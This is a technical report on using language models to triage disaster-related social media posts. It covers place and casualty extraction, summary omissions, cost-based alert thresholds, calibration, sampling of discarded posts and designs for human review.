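| Time | When the post first appeared | "now" |

If the field for the number of people accepts only a whole number, the model has to choose four or five, and the record no longer shows any doubt. The time can also become misleading when people copy the post, as the sender asks them to. "Now" still refers to when the sender wrote it, but the copy has a later timestamp, so a six-hour-old water level looks current.

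The third column lets a reviewer check each value quickly. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) describes a system that extracts disaster impacts and place names from public documents for the UN's disaster risk office. Its records show the source of each value and the system's confidence in it. Even so, the developers intend them only for databases that people review, and they rule out operational use.

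### Which place needs help

Some uses of disaster posts tolerate vague locations. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) describes a study that used tweets about the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes in California to produce a fairly stable map of damage by county within about 12 to 14 hours. A crew looking for one house needs a far more precise location than the county.

People in danger often describe their location without using a place name that standard software recognises. *Geo-knowledge-guided GPT models improve the extraction of location descriptions* (2023) combined a GPT model with knowledge of how people describe locations, using only 22 examples. The combined system improved on the usual name-finding tools by more than 40%.

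A post may also name places that don't need help. Hameed, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts*, give the example of a tweet about a damaged canal in Pakistan. The tweet also mentions the dam that feeds the canal and the province it irrigates, but doesn't report damage to either. In their collection of 1,461 tweets from 19 disasters, nearly a third of the places mentioned were not directly affected.

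The team tested how well Llama models identified affected places. The table restates the published precision and recall as results per 100 affected places.

| Model | Found | Missed | Wrong places added | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 89 | 11 | about 55 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 83 | 17 | about 45 | 0.73 |
| The same small model, fine-tuned | 70 | 30 | about 21 | 0.74 |

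Fine-tuning the small model gave the best F1 score by a narrow margin, but the model then missed 30 affected places instead of 17. For a rescue team, the slightly higher score doesn't justify the extra misses, because a reviewer with the post open can cross out an extra place but may never learn of a missing one. Fine-tuning helped more with impacts (the words for what had happened, such as "flooded" or "dead"), raising the F1 score from 0.49 to 0.69 and recall from 0.44 to 0.66.

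In tweets about the 2019 earthquake in Pakistan, a model tuned on the other disasters found only half of the affected places, compared with 77% for Hurricane Harvey and for the 2018 wildfires in Greece. Only about half of the places named in the Pakistan tweets were affected, which made the task harder. The gap is large, but the exact figure is uncertain because the Pakistan test had only 89 tweets.

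Some errors were near misses, such as "Marlborough" for "Marlborough Sounds". Others were invented places, many of which a simple program could remove by deleting any place that didn't appear in the tweet. On the easier task of listing every place mentioned, this raised the large model's precision from 0.66 to 0.78 and left its recall at 0.92. The check can't catch a place that the tweet mentions but the model wrongly marks as affected.

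These scores give little evidence of how well the models handle calls for rescue, because Hameed and colleagues left urgent requests out of the collection. They considered such posts less informative for emergency response, which is a strange judgement if the response includes rescue. They also told the models to ignore vague locations. A model following that instruction might keep "Canal Road" from the insulin post and drop "behind the temple", the part that identifies the house.

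#### From a name to a point on the map

Software then has to match the place name to coordinates. Suppose two flooded towns both have a temple on a Canal Road. A map service may return the one in the larger town first, and the record will show a precise marker with no sign that the location is uncertain. Limiting the search to the disaster area doesn't help, because both towns are in it.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterTD*, tested this step on 1,000 pictures tweeted during Hurricane Harvey. GPT-4o read the street signs, shop names and SOS messages in each picture, and a map service turned them into coordinates. The researchers then tried to correct the results by comparing each picture with aerial and street-level images of the candidate places.

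| Text in the picture | Within 1 km, map service only | Within 50 m, map service only | Within 1 km, after comparison | Within 50 m, after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear name or message | 60% | 42% | 79% | 56% |
| One ambiguous name | 30% | 10% | 65% | 36% |
| All pictures | 47% | 28% | 72% | 47% |

GPT-4o recognised the names correctly in 88% of the pictures, so most failures came later, in deciding which place a name meant. One picture contained only "Crawford 3100", and the wrong candidates were 9 and 13 kilometres from the correct place. Comparing images helped most with ambiguous names like this one.

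A boat crew needs a location accurate to roughly the 50-metre standard, but more than half of the pictures still failed it after the comparison. The average error was 11 kilometres and the median was 0.7 kilometres, so some of the wrong answers were very far off. The team had also chosen pictures with clear geographic clues, so results on ordinary pictures would probably be worse. A newer model might choose better between candidates, but it can't do much with a picture that shows only a chain restaurant's sign and a flooded car park.

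#### When the post gives no place

A program can fill an empty place field with the location from the sender's profile or with the phone's coordinates. This is risky because the sender may not be where help is needed. Hameed and colleagues give the example of a tweet from someone whose parents were stranded without food or water in Chengannur, in the Indian state of Kerala. If the sender was writing from Dubai, the phone's coordinates would give Dubai instead of Chengannur.

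If the software guesses which town the sender meant, the record should keep the guess separate from the sender's own words and list every plausible town, so that a reviewer can ask which one is right.

### Counting the dead, the injured and the missing

#### Finding the number

Many casualty reports don't give the number of victims as a digit. Zhong, Dhuliawala and Stoehr (2023), in *Extracting Victim Counts from Text*, compared methods for finding counts in descriptions of disasters and armed conflicts, mostly from news. To count the deaths in "a 4-year-old girl and her mother were found dead", a reader has to ignore the 4 and infer that two people died. When a text reported the deaths of one child and four women, the simpler methods, which rely on grammar or word patterns, returned 1 instead of 5.

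The best method, a small language model with extra training on arithmetic, gave the exact number of injured people in 81%, 50% and 44% of cases across three collections. Simple pattern matching was exactly right in between 6% and 26% of cases. These models are old and today's would surely do better, but posts are messier than news.

The simpler methods often answered zero when people were injured. For triage this is the worst wrong answer, because it turns a casualty report into a report of no casualties. "Unknown" is safer. The Global Terrorism Database uses "Unknown" or the code −99 when there is evidence of deaths but no figure, according to *Modification of GTD from Flat File Format to OLAP for Data Mining* (2011). (A program that totals the column has to skip that code, or it will subtract 99 deaths each time.)

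A reviewer could use confidence scores to decide which counts to check, but only if the scores are accurate. Zhong and colleagues had one model choose among three ranges for a count (up to 3, 4 to 10, more than 10), and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. Adjusting the scores with labelled examples from the same collection cut the gap to 6 points, but nobody has such examples in the first hours of a new disaster.

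#### Telling the dead from the injured and the missing

The right response to a casualty figure depends on what it counts. Three people trapped alive need a rescue crew immediately, unlike three injured people already in hospital. "Missing" is the least certain condition, since the person may be under rubble or have a dead phone.

The category that the sorting model assigned doesn't show whether a figure counts deaths or injuries, because HumAID puts injured and dead people together. Models trained on one kind of count also don't work as well on another. When Zhong and colleagues tested their best model in settings such as training on deaths and answering about injuries, the share of exact answers fell by 18 points on average. Hameed and colleagues' prompts told the model to leave numbers out, so "100 dead" became "dead".

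#### Four posts about one building

These invented posts appear over three hours:

> 09:10 Sunrise flats on Mill Street just came down, I can hear three people calling from underneath

> 09:50 Hospital says two dead and five injured from Sunrise flats

> 10:30 omg 2 killed 5 hurt in the Mill St collapse, praying for everyone

> 12:15 they brought out two more bodies at Sunrise. my uncle is still under there, he answered us ten minutes ago

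| Post | Dead | Injured | Trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Unknown | Unknown | 3 |
| 09:50 | 2 | 5 | Unknown |
| 10:30 | 2 | 5 | Unknown |
| 12:15 | 2 more | Unknown | At least 1 |

A program that adds up the columns gets six dead, ten injured and four trapped. The third post repeats the second, so its figures should not be added. Because it gives the street instead of the name of the building, a program could also mistake it for a report of a second collapse and call for a second crew.

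The fourth post reports two additional deaths rather than a total, which brings the count to four. A program that keeps only the latest or highest number will report two.

Under the Global Terrorism Database's written rule for conflicting figures, human coders usually take the number from the most recent source, or the majority figure if several recent sources disagree. Applied mechanically, this rule would give two deaths here, because it treats every reported figure as a total. Majority voting also works poorly on social media, because fifty people copying the 09:50 post would add fifty votes for the old figure without adding any evidence.

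The best reading of all four posts is four dead, five injured and at least one person trapped alive. These figures are uncertain because the two bodies may belong to people who were calling at 09:10, and one of the five injured may since have died in hospital. A useful record would list each claim and its time under the running total.

The casualty report about the uncle matters more than getting the count right, because someone could still act on it. If the system merges the last post into an entry that reads "Sunrise flats: 4 dead, 5 injured", the toll is right but the entry leaves him out.

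### Estimating deaths after an earthquake

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs PAGER, a system that forecasts deaths and economic losses within about 30 minutes of a significant earthquake anywhere in the world. Early casualty figures can improve these forecasts, but staff have had to collect them from news media by hand. In *Near-real-time earthquake-induced fatality estimation*, Wang, Engler and colleagues (2024) automated this work in three stages.

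First, a language model with a few examples in its prompt extracts claims about deaths and injuries from posts in several languages. The second stage looks for the most credible figure among the conflicting claims, taking account of physical constraints and of changes over time. (One such constraint might be that the number of people killed can't fall.) The third stage uses Bayes' rule to update the forecast:

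$$P(\text{final toll} \mid \text{reports}) \propto P(\text{reports} \mid \text{final toll}) \times P(\text{final toll})$$

The last term is the forecast of the final toll before any reports arrive. The term before it is how likely the reports would be if a given final toll were correct. Forty reported deaths in the first hour would make a final toll of ten very unlikely and raise the probability of a toll of several hundred.

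Wang and colleagues ran the system in real time on earthquakes in 2021 and 2022. It retrieved casualty figures faster than USGS staff did, with comparable accuracy. This is good evidence that software can take over the tedious job of collecting these figures. But the comparison doesn't measure the system's error against final tolls, because staff's early figures can also be far too low while many of the dead are still under buildings.

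Final tolls also vary by source. *Assessing On-the-Ground Disaster Impact Using Online Data Sources* (2025) found that social media and news reported deaths and injuries in Orange County, Florida, after Hurricane Irma, while the official loss database recorded none. One reason may be that the database counts only direct losses, while news and posts include deaths that the storm may not have caused directly.

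A good estimate of total deaths helps an aid agency decide how much to send, but it is almost useless for detecting missed reports. If the estimate is 990 and the true toll is 1,000, the error is 1%, but the ten people left out could all have been in one building that no crew visited.

Forecasts can also influence which posts people believe. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) has a model judge whether a post about an earthquake is plausible, using PAGER's estimates of shaking and losses. This could help catch hoaxes. But a true report of a collapse in a town where PAGER predicted little damage would look implausible, and responders would have fewer other reasons to go there.

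### Why summaries lose single requests

Emergency teams use summaries to brief a new shift or report to officials. A summary has limited space, so it tends to keep what many posts repeat. As a rough illustration, suppose each mention of a fact has a 5% chance of carrying that fact into the summary, independently of the others. A fact with $n$ mentions then appears with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

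A bridge closure that 100 people mention has a 99.4% chance of appearing, a shelter with 20 mentions has a 64% chance, and a plea that one family posted once has a 5% chance. Removing duplicates before summarising reduces this bias towards frequently mentioned details, but it can delete a household's post, as it can during collection. A language model can also overlook a detail because of where it appears in a long input.

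#### What CrisisFACTS measured

CrisisFACTS, the successor to TREC Incident Streams, tested automatic summaries in 2022 and 2023. In the first year, 23 systems produced a daily list of facts about each of eight disasters from Twitter, Reddit, Facebook and news (McCreadie and Buntain, 2023, *CrisisFACTS*). Human assessors had compiled their own lists, and others could then check which of those facts the systems had included. The main measure, comprehensiveness, is a kind of recall, calculated as the share of the assessors' facts that a system's summary covers.

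The best systems covered about 20% to 21% of the facts for a day, even though each summary could contain as many items as the assessors' list for that day. The organisers' baselines, which were simple search systems, did about as well as the best entries. Assessors checked only about 60% of most systems' items, so true coverage was probably somewhat higher. Coverage also builds up over several days, but later coverage doesn't help someone who needs a boat on the first day.

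Even this low figure doesn't measure how often summaries leave out pleas for help. The assessors recorded facts that would belong on the form that US incident commanders use for status reports, such as evacuations, road closures and the number of casualties. Every fact counted equally, so on a day with 50 facts, leaving out a trapped family would lower a system's score by two percentage points, as much as leaving out "50% containment" of a wildfire.

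The organisers changed the method in 2023, when some of the systems were built on GPT models. According to *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024), they built the list of facts from the competing systems' own summaries, using software to merge similar items. As with the pooled labels in Incident Streams, a plea that every system left out didn't count as missed. The software could also have merged two pleas with different house numbers into one fact. The 2023 scores are therefore a worse guide to omissions than the 2022 scores, though they can still show which systems covered more than others.

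CrisisFACTS ended after that year and never tested current models, which might well produce much fuller summaries. There seems to be no published measurement of how often summaries of disaster posts leave out individual requests for rescue.

Agencies can keep urgent requests and reports of trapped people out of the summary and list them separately, each with a link to the original post. An ordinary program can then compare the identification numbers of the posts that went in with those on the list and flag any that are missing. The summary can cover roads, shelters and weather, where repetition is a reasonable sign of importance.

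### Do safety filters block graphic casualty reports?

A picture of a crushed leg may be the most informative casualty report a hospital gets that hour, but it may also resemble the material that AI companies' safety filters are meant to block. No study appears to have measured how often these filters block disaster posts. McDaniel and colleagues saw few refusals, and those involved pornography, hate speech and foul language.

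The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of content. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemini refused to score about 1.1% of the inputs. Among inputs the researchers found by searching for specific types of content, the refusal rate was about 0.7% for shocking and graphic material and 4.8% for nudity. These rates are based on only 23 refusals. The higher rate for nudity may still matter after a disaster, because people pulled from rubble or treated for burns are often partly undressed.

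The program's handling of refusals matters as much as the refusal rate. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), the model refused to classify 144 hateful or possibly hateful memes. The researchers needed a label for each meme, so they counted every refusal as "hateful", assuming that hateful content had triggered the filter. A disaster system that labels refused posts "not humanitarian" by default would instead discard the posts most likely to show serious injuries. Like other posts without a usable label, these should go to a person, marked as possible casualty reports and with a warning about what they may contain.

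## Setting the alert threshold and checking discarded posts

A reviewer can often correct a wrong place or a garbled count, but only in a post that reaches the review queue. The alert threshold determines which posts get there. An agency can set it by weighing the consequences of a missed report against those of a false alarm.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a post has probability $p$ of being urgent. If the system passes it on, there is a $1-p$ chance of a false alarm, which costs $C_{\text{false}}$. If the system discards it, there is a chance $p$ of a missed report, which costs $C_{\text{miss}}$. Passing it on is cheaper on average when

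$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule for any choice between two classes. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The system should then forward a post that has a 1% chance of needing action.

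The ratio is easier to judge as reading time. At ten seconds a post, an agency that picks 200 is willing to spend about 33 minutes of one person's time on false alarms to find one more urgent post. That seems too little for a family stranded on a roof and may be too much for a request for blankets, so the ratio can differ by type of request. The threshold is 0.1% for posts about trapped people if missing one is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and 17% for appeals for money if missing one is only five times as bad.

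A false alarm can also take up more than the reviewer's reading time. Suppose reviewers mistake one in 500 false alarms for a real emergency and send a boat on a wasted two-hour trip. That adds an average of about 14 seconds per false alarm to the ten seconds of reading, which raises the threshold from 0.5% to about 1.2%.

### Can a model supply the probability?

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, which means that about 2% of the posts given a 2% chance of being urgent really are urgent. Ranking posts correctly isn't enough. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 posts a 0.2% chance. The rule discards them all, with about 20 expected to be urgent. If the true chance is 1%, the rule has discarded about 100 urgent posts that it should have passed on.

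The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model for one, but the answers are coarse. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), stated confidence typically took six distinct levels, and a median of 58% of test cases shared the most common one. The stronger models still ranked cases well, but if more than half the posts have the same score, a threshold has to pass or discard all of those posts together. If the model answers in whole percentages, a threshold of 0.5% can only separate posts scored 0 from those scored 1% or higher.

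*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Before a model writes each digit of its answer, it assigns a probability to every digit it could write. A program can average over those possibilities instead of taking the digits the model happened to pick:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{first digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{second digit} = d)$$

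If the model has a 70% chance of writing 00 and a 30% chance of writing 01, the score is 0.3%. With Qwen3-32B, weighting the possible answers by their probabilities in this way raised the number of distinct scores from at most 12 to at least 630. The method requires access to the digit probabilities, which not every provider gives, and the finer scores aren't necessarily accurate.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. In triage, overconfidence is most dangerous when the label is "not urgent". A model may be 99.8% sure of that label on posts where it is right only 97% of the time. Those posts have a 3% chance of being urgent, six times the threshold, but the system discards them because the model puts the chance at 0.2%.

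Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had eight models score texts for qualities such as politeness and estimate how likely each score was to be close to the human one. The average gap between these estimates and actual accuracy ranged from 34 to 54 percentage points across the models. GPT-5-mini's scores followed the human ranking most closely, but its gap was still 47 points. Matching a human score on a scale of 0 to 100 is harder than deciding whether a post is urgent, so the gaps in triage may well be smaller.

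The best evidence for disaster tweets comes from Ativo and colleagues, who measured the same kind of gap on HumAID. A small classifier trained on all the available labels was off by 11 points on average. Classifiers trained on few labels were off by 6 to 41 points, depending on the method and the number of labels. With five labels per category, the most accurate method was not the best calibrated. The researchers reported no figure for GPT-4o's own labels.

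Even the lowest of these errors is more than ten times the 0.5% threshold. The comparison is rough, because the measure averages over all posts and concerns the category the model chose. A classifier could score badly on this measure and still give sensible probabilities to posts that are almost certainly not urgent. The rule requires that about one in 200 of the posts given a 0.5% chance of being urgent turn out to be urgent, and none of these studies tested this.

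Averaging several confidence scores from a model doesn't necessarily help either. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* averaged three confidence scores from Gemma 2 for each judgement, generated at different temperatures, and many of the averages were still 100%.

#### Correcting the scores

With labelled examples, a program can learn to convert a model's scores into more accurate ones. Wang, Deng and Yang tested four methods, using 1,000 labelled texts per task. Two of them often cut the error from above 40 points to below 3, but tended to pull all the scores towards the average. If 2% of posts are urgent, for example, a program that gives every post a 2% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless, because a 0.5% threshold would pass on every post. Another method, temperature scaling, kept the scores more spread out but left errors of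 at least 15 points for two small models. An agency should therefore check both the error and the spread of the scores.

Calibration also fails when the base rate changes. Suppose an agency calibrates a model on a test set in which 10% of posts are urgent, then uses it on a stream in which 1% are. Elkan showed how to adjust the probabilities. Written in terms of odds, with $b$ the old base rate, $b'$ the new one and $p'$ the corrected probability, the adjustment is

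$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

A post that scored 5% on the old scale now has a probability of about 0.48%, just under the threshold. Without the correction, the system would pass on many posts whose chance of being urgent is far below the threshold. The opposite error is worse, because a model calibrated in a quiet week will score posts too low at the height of a flood, and the system will discard posts it should pass on.

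The formula assumes that the proportion of urgent posts has changed but the wording within each group, urgent and other, has not. In a new disaster the wording changes too, so the correction is a starting point, and an agency still has to check it on local posts.

#### Choosing the threshold by trial

An agency can also set the threshold without using probabilities. It labels a few thousand posts, tries every possible threshold on them, and keeps the one with the lowest total of false alarms and misses, weighted by seriousness. This only requires the model to rank posts reasonably well, which language models seem better at than giving calibrated probabilities.

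*Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (Sheng and Ling, 2006) compared this approach with the formula on 12 datasets, on subjects such as breast cancer and credit. The search did clearly better on nine and tied on one, but the cost ratios tested went no higher than 20 to 1. At 200 to 1, the search will accept up to 200 more false alarms to catch one more urgent post. With perhaps 20 urgent posts in the labelled set, a single oddly worded one could therefore move the threshold a long way.

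### What a threshold costs in reading time

Suppose a system collects 115,000 posts in a day, flags 15,000 and discards 100,000. At ten seconds per post, the flagged posts take about 42 hours to read, or just over five eight-hour shifts. If they arrived evenly, two people reading around the clock could keep up. If half of them arrived in the worst four hours, keeping up would take five or six people during those hours.

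Now suppose the agency has two volunteers for eight hours each. They can read 5,760 posts, and the other 9,240 stay in the queue. If the queue is sorted with the posts most likely to be urgent first, the real threshold is the score of the last post they read, whatever the official threshold is. Lowering the official threshold would only lengthen the unread part of the queue. It would also improve the system's test results, because every flagged post counts as passed on in a test.

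When readers are this short of time, reading a false alarm for ten seconds means another post goes unread, so the order of the queue matters more than the threshold. The best order ranks posts by the probability that they report a need, multiplied by the harm of missing that need. A post with a 2% chance of coming from a trapped family, with the harm set at 1,000, scores 20. A post with a 50% chance of being a request for blankets, with the harm set at 10, scores 5 and can wait.

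The formula is still useful for deciding whether to find more readers. If the last post the volunteers reached had a 3% chance of being urgent, another reader would at first find about one urgent post in every 33, or one every five and a half minutes. An agency willing to spend half an hour of a reader's time to find one urgent post should add that reader.

### Filtering by completeness

Another way to shorten the queue is to keep only the posts that contain enough detail to act on. Molek and colleagues tested this on HumAID with the same small models they had used for sorting. A model answers six questions about each tweet, based on the ETHANE headings, and the tweet gets a point for each item it states. For a request, the six items are:

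- where people need help
- what kind of incident caused the need
- hazards that could stop aid workers
- how to get in or out
- what people need
- how many people need it

The agency then sets a minimum score, and the system discards everything below it. The prompt limited the models to counting what a tweet explicitly states. GPT-4o's answers served as the reference, so a tweet "qualifies" if GPT-4o gave it at least the minimum score. The table shows the model that found the most qualifying tweets in each case and, for casualties, a more selective alternative.

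| Category and minimum score | Model | Qualifying tweets | Found | Forwarded in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, at least 4 | Gemma3 | 18 | 16 (89%) | 97 of 1,651 |
| Requests, at least 3 | Gemma3 | 159 | 151 (95%) | 642 of 1,651 |
| Injured or dead, at least 4 | Gemma3 | 382 | 355 (93%) | 2,017 of 4,236 |
| Injured or dead, at least 4 | Qwen3 | 382 | 291 (76%) | 844 of 4,236 |
| Injured or dead, at least 3 | Qwen3 | 2,829 | 2,293 (81%) | 2,677 of 4,236 |

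With a minimum of four on casualties, Gemma3 found 64 more qualifying tweets than Qwen3 but forwarded 1,173 more tweets overall. Reviewers would therefore read about 18 extra tweets, which takes three minutes, for each additional qualifying one. If the cost ratio above is even roughly right, Gemma3 is clearly the better choice.

#### What the recall figures leave out

The recall figures of 89% and 95% cover only the tweets that state enough of the six items to qualify. People had labelled all 1,651 tweets in the first two rows as requests or urgent needs, but 1,492 of them (90%) state fewer than three items. A filter that worked perfectly with a minimum of three would discard all 1,492. With a minimum of four, it would discard 1,633 and keep 18.

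Some requests escaped being discarded only because Gemma3 made mistakes. With a minimum of four, it forwarded 81 requests that did not qualify, and a more accurate model would have forwarded fewer. The test counts these 81 as false alarms, although people had labelled every one of them a request. The study reports a 94% reduction in workload for this setting, all of which came from discarding requests in this test.

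The 1,492 posts include appeals for money as well as pleas for rescue, and a low score doesn't distinguish between them. "Trapped on roof, 14 Canal Road, help" states a place and perhaps a need, so it scores only one or two, but it gives enough information to send a boat at once. The insulin post states a place, a need and a number of people but doesn't mention the flood, so it scores three and fails a minimum of four. A post saying that an earthquake has left 30 people without water and that debris blocks the road would score at least four, even though it gives no location.

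Casualty tweets score higher, with two thirds stating at least three items. This is probably partly because many are news headlines, which tend to give the place, the incident and the number of casualties in one line. A neighbour at the scene may give only the street. A completeness filter applied to casualty tweets therefore probably favours reports that responders have already seen.

Molek and colleagues acknowledge that responders may be unable to act without a location, so equal weights are unlikely to suit real use, and that the study doesn't establish whether any given score makes a tweet actionable. They tested on tweets that people had already sorted, so the figures leave out requests that a model would have miscategorized at that step.

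#### How reliable the reference scores are

One author checked GPT-4o's answers on 60 tweets, 20 from each category, and agreed with 356 of 360. This is less convincing than it looks, because requests state only about 1.2 of the six items on average, so a program that always answered "not stated" would agree with GPT-4o about 80% of the time. Only about one request in 90 qualifies when the minimum is four items, so a random 20 would probably include none. If GPT-4o was wrong on the same 1.1% of all its answers about requests, it made about 110 errors. A handful of errors that moved requests above or below the minimum would noticeably change the group of 18 that qualified.

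The score seems more useful for deciding how to handle a post than for deciding whether anyone sees it. A low score on a plea for rescue is a reason to write back and ask for the missing detail. A post that gives an address and a need could go straight to a dispatcher, even if it lacks other information.

### Reading a sample of the discarded posts

An agency can estimate how many urgent reports its filter missed by reading a random sample of the discarded posts. Lawyers also need to estimate what was missed when software picks which of a company's documents they should read. They call the share of relevant documents among the unread ones elusion, a measure that Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) discuss in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. The first filter in this reference discarded 9,200 posts, including 40 urgent ones, so its elusion is 0.43%.

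Suppose staff read 3,000 of the 100,000 discarded posts, chosen at random, and none is urgent. (Who should read them is a question of how the agency organises its review.) There may still be urgent posts among the rest. If a share $r$ of the pile is urgent, the chance of finding none in $n$ posts is about $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

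If a sample of 3,000 discarded posts contains no urgent ones, $r$ is 0.1%, so we can be 95% confident that at most about 100 urgent posts remain in the pile. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of three" when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect.

If the 3,000 posts had included three urgent ones, the best estimate would be 100 missed reports, with a plausible range from about 20 to 290. An agency can also use the bound to calculate a minimum for recall. If reviewers found 400 urgent posts in the queue and at most 100 remain in the pile, the filter caught at least 80% of the urgent posts it received. The sample doesn't cover posts that the system never collected.

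#### Why rare requests make this expensive

Reading 3,000 posts takes more than eight hours, and as many as 100 reports could still have been missed. To lower that upper bound to ten, staff would have to read about 26,000 posts. That would take 72 hours, far longer than reading the whole flagged queue.

Reading discarded posts at random turns up few urgent ones. In one news category that Lewis, Yang and Frieder used, 0.24% of documents were relevant, so finding one at random meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones. Requests for search and rescue were slightly rarer among the labelled tweets in TREC's 2021 data. They should be even rarer among discarded posts, since the filter has already removed most of them. If 100 remain among 100,000 posts, a reader will find one about every two and three quarter hours.

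An agency should base the size of its sample on the number of missed urgent posts it could tolerate, rather than on a standard margin of error. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among legal reviewers on samples of 2,399 documents, which give elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. This rule of thumb can mislead an agency, because two percent of 100,000 posts is 2,000 posts, which could be more than all the urgent posts in the stream. That margin is a worst case, and a sample of 2,399 with no urgent posts would put the upper limit on misses at about 125.

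The bound also holds for only one test. Suppose an agency adjusts its filter whenever a sample contains an urgent post, samples again, and stops at the first clean result. A filter that misses 100 posts has about a 5% chance of passing each test. If the adjustments don't reduce the number of missed posts, the chance that it passes at least once in five tries is about 22%. Lewis, Yang and Frieder describe this bias in legal practice, where reviewers often repeat the test until they find nothing. An agency that samples every day should report all the results and any changes to the filter, not just the latest clean result.

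Small groups need to be sampled separately. If 10,000 of the discarded posts are in a minority language, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 300 of them. Even if none of those 300 are urgent, the discarded posts in that language could still include 100 missed urgent reports.

#### Sampling before the filter

Another option is to measure recall directly by sampling the whole stream and checking how many of the urgent posts in the sample the filter flags. Calculations by Lewis, Yang and Frieder imply, with 95% confidence, that recall is at least 80% if the filter flags all of 14 urgent posts, 28 of 30 or 135 of 158.

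If 2% of posts are urgent, staff would find 14 urgent posts by reading about 700, which takes two hours. At TREC's rate for rescue requests, finding 14 would mean reading about 7,400 posts, which takes 20 hours. The method therefore works well for urgent requests as a broad group early in a disaster, but badly for the rarest and most serious kinds.

#### Sampling near the threshold

If the model ranks posts well, most of the urgent posts it misses should score just below the threshold. Suppose 50 of 100,000 discarded posts are urgent, with 40 among the 10,000 highest-scoring and ten among the other 90,000. Staff who read a simple random sample of 3,000 would find one or two. If they instead read 2,000 from the higher-scoring group and 1,000 from the rest, they would find about eight. To estimate the total, they would count each urgent post found in the higher-scoring group as five and each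 one found in the rest as 90.

This finds more people who need help, but it gives a weaker guarantee. If reviewers read only 1,000 posts from the lower group and find none urgent, up to 270 urgent posts could remain there, compared with up to 100 in the whole pile after a simple random sample that finds none. A model's confident mistakes also end up in the lower group, and the fine-tuned Llama described earlier was on average 97% confident in its wrong answers. An agency with the capacity to do both should keep the simple random sample for the estimate and also read the posts near the threshold.

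Reading posts near the threshold also tests whether the threshold is right, without relying on the model's probabilities. At a cost ratio of 200, a group of posts is worth sending to staff if more than about 0.5% are urgent. Eight urgent posts in 2,000 is 0.4%, so the threshold is about right. If staff found 30, the rate would be 1.5%, and they should lower the threshold and read the other 8,000 posts in the group. That would take 22 hours and uncover about 120 more urgent posts.

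## Designs for human review

People can take part in triage by auditing discarded posts, training the filter, checking its alerts or reading posts in a language they know. An agency can combine these designs. The designs differ in what a person sees, when they see it and what their decision changes.

| Design | What the person sees | When | What the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling a sample | Posts that the software picks for training | While the filter is learning | How the filter sorts later posts |
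| Confirming alerts | Every post above the alert threshold | Before a responder sees it | Whether that post goes to a responder |
| Deferral | Posts the model is unsure about | After the model has handled the others | Whether those posts go to a responder |
| Ranking only | The whole stream, most urgent first | Whenever someone has time | Which request gets a response next |
| Auditing | A sample of discarded posts | At set times during the response | What happens to those posts, and where the threshold sits |
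| Review by language or place | Posts the reader is well placed to understand | As they arrive | The translation, location and category |

### Labelling a sample to train the filter

Imran, Castillo and colleagues (2014) describe AIDR (Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response), a free platform on which volunteers train a classifier during a disaster. The person running it enters keywords or a region and defines categories such as "needs" or "damage". The software shows volunteers the tweets whose labels should improve the classifier most, and they choose a category for each. The classifier learns from these labels and sorts the rest of the stream automatically. It keeps learning as more labels come in.

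The team tried this after an earthquake in Pakistan in September 2013, at the request of OCHA, the UN's office for coordinating humanitarian aid. Volunteers from the Standby Task Force, an online group, took about six hours to label about 1,000 tweets as informative or not, and about 200 were informative. The classifier reached an AUC of up to 80%, meaning it would score a random informative tweet above a random uninformative one up to 80% of the time. But "informative" covered damage and donations as well as casualties, so the test doesn't show how many rescue requests the classifier would have missed. OCHA has also used AIDR in other disasters, including the Nepal earthquake and Typhoon Hagupit, according to *Twitter as a Lifeline* (2016).

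Labelling catches errors that a filter makes repeatedly. If the filter keeps treating posts about water on the stairs as plumbing complaints, a few corrected labels can change how it sorts the next ones. Labelling can't recover a single post that the filter misfiles later, because nobody reads it. It also works poorly for rare requests. At the rate of rescue requests in TREC's 2021 data, 1,000 random posts would include about two.

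When a volunteer labels a family's request for rescue, the label becomes a training example for the software. The family benefits only if the system can also pass the request to a dispatcher who can send a boat.

In 2013 the classifier couldn't start sorting tweets until volunteers had labelled enough of them. A language model can start from written definitions, so volunteers could use the six hours once spent on labelling to check its answers and find definitions that need rewriting.

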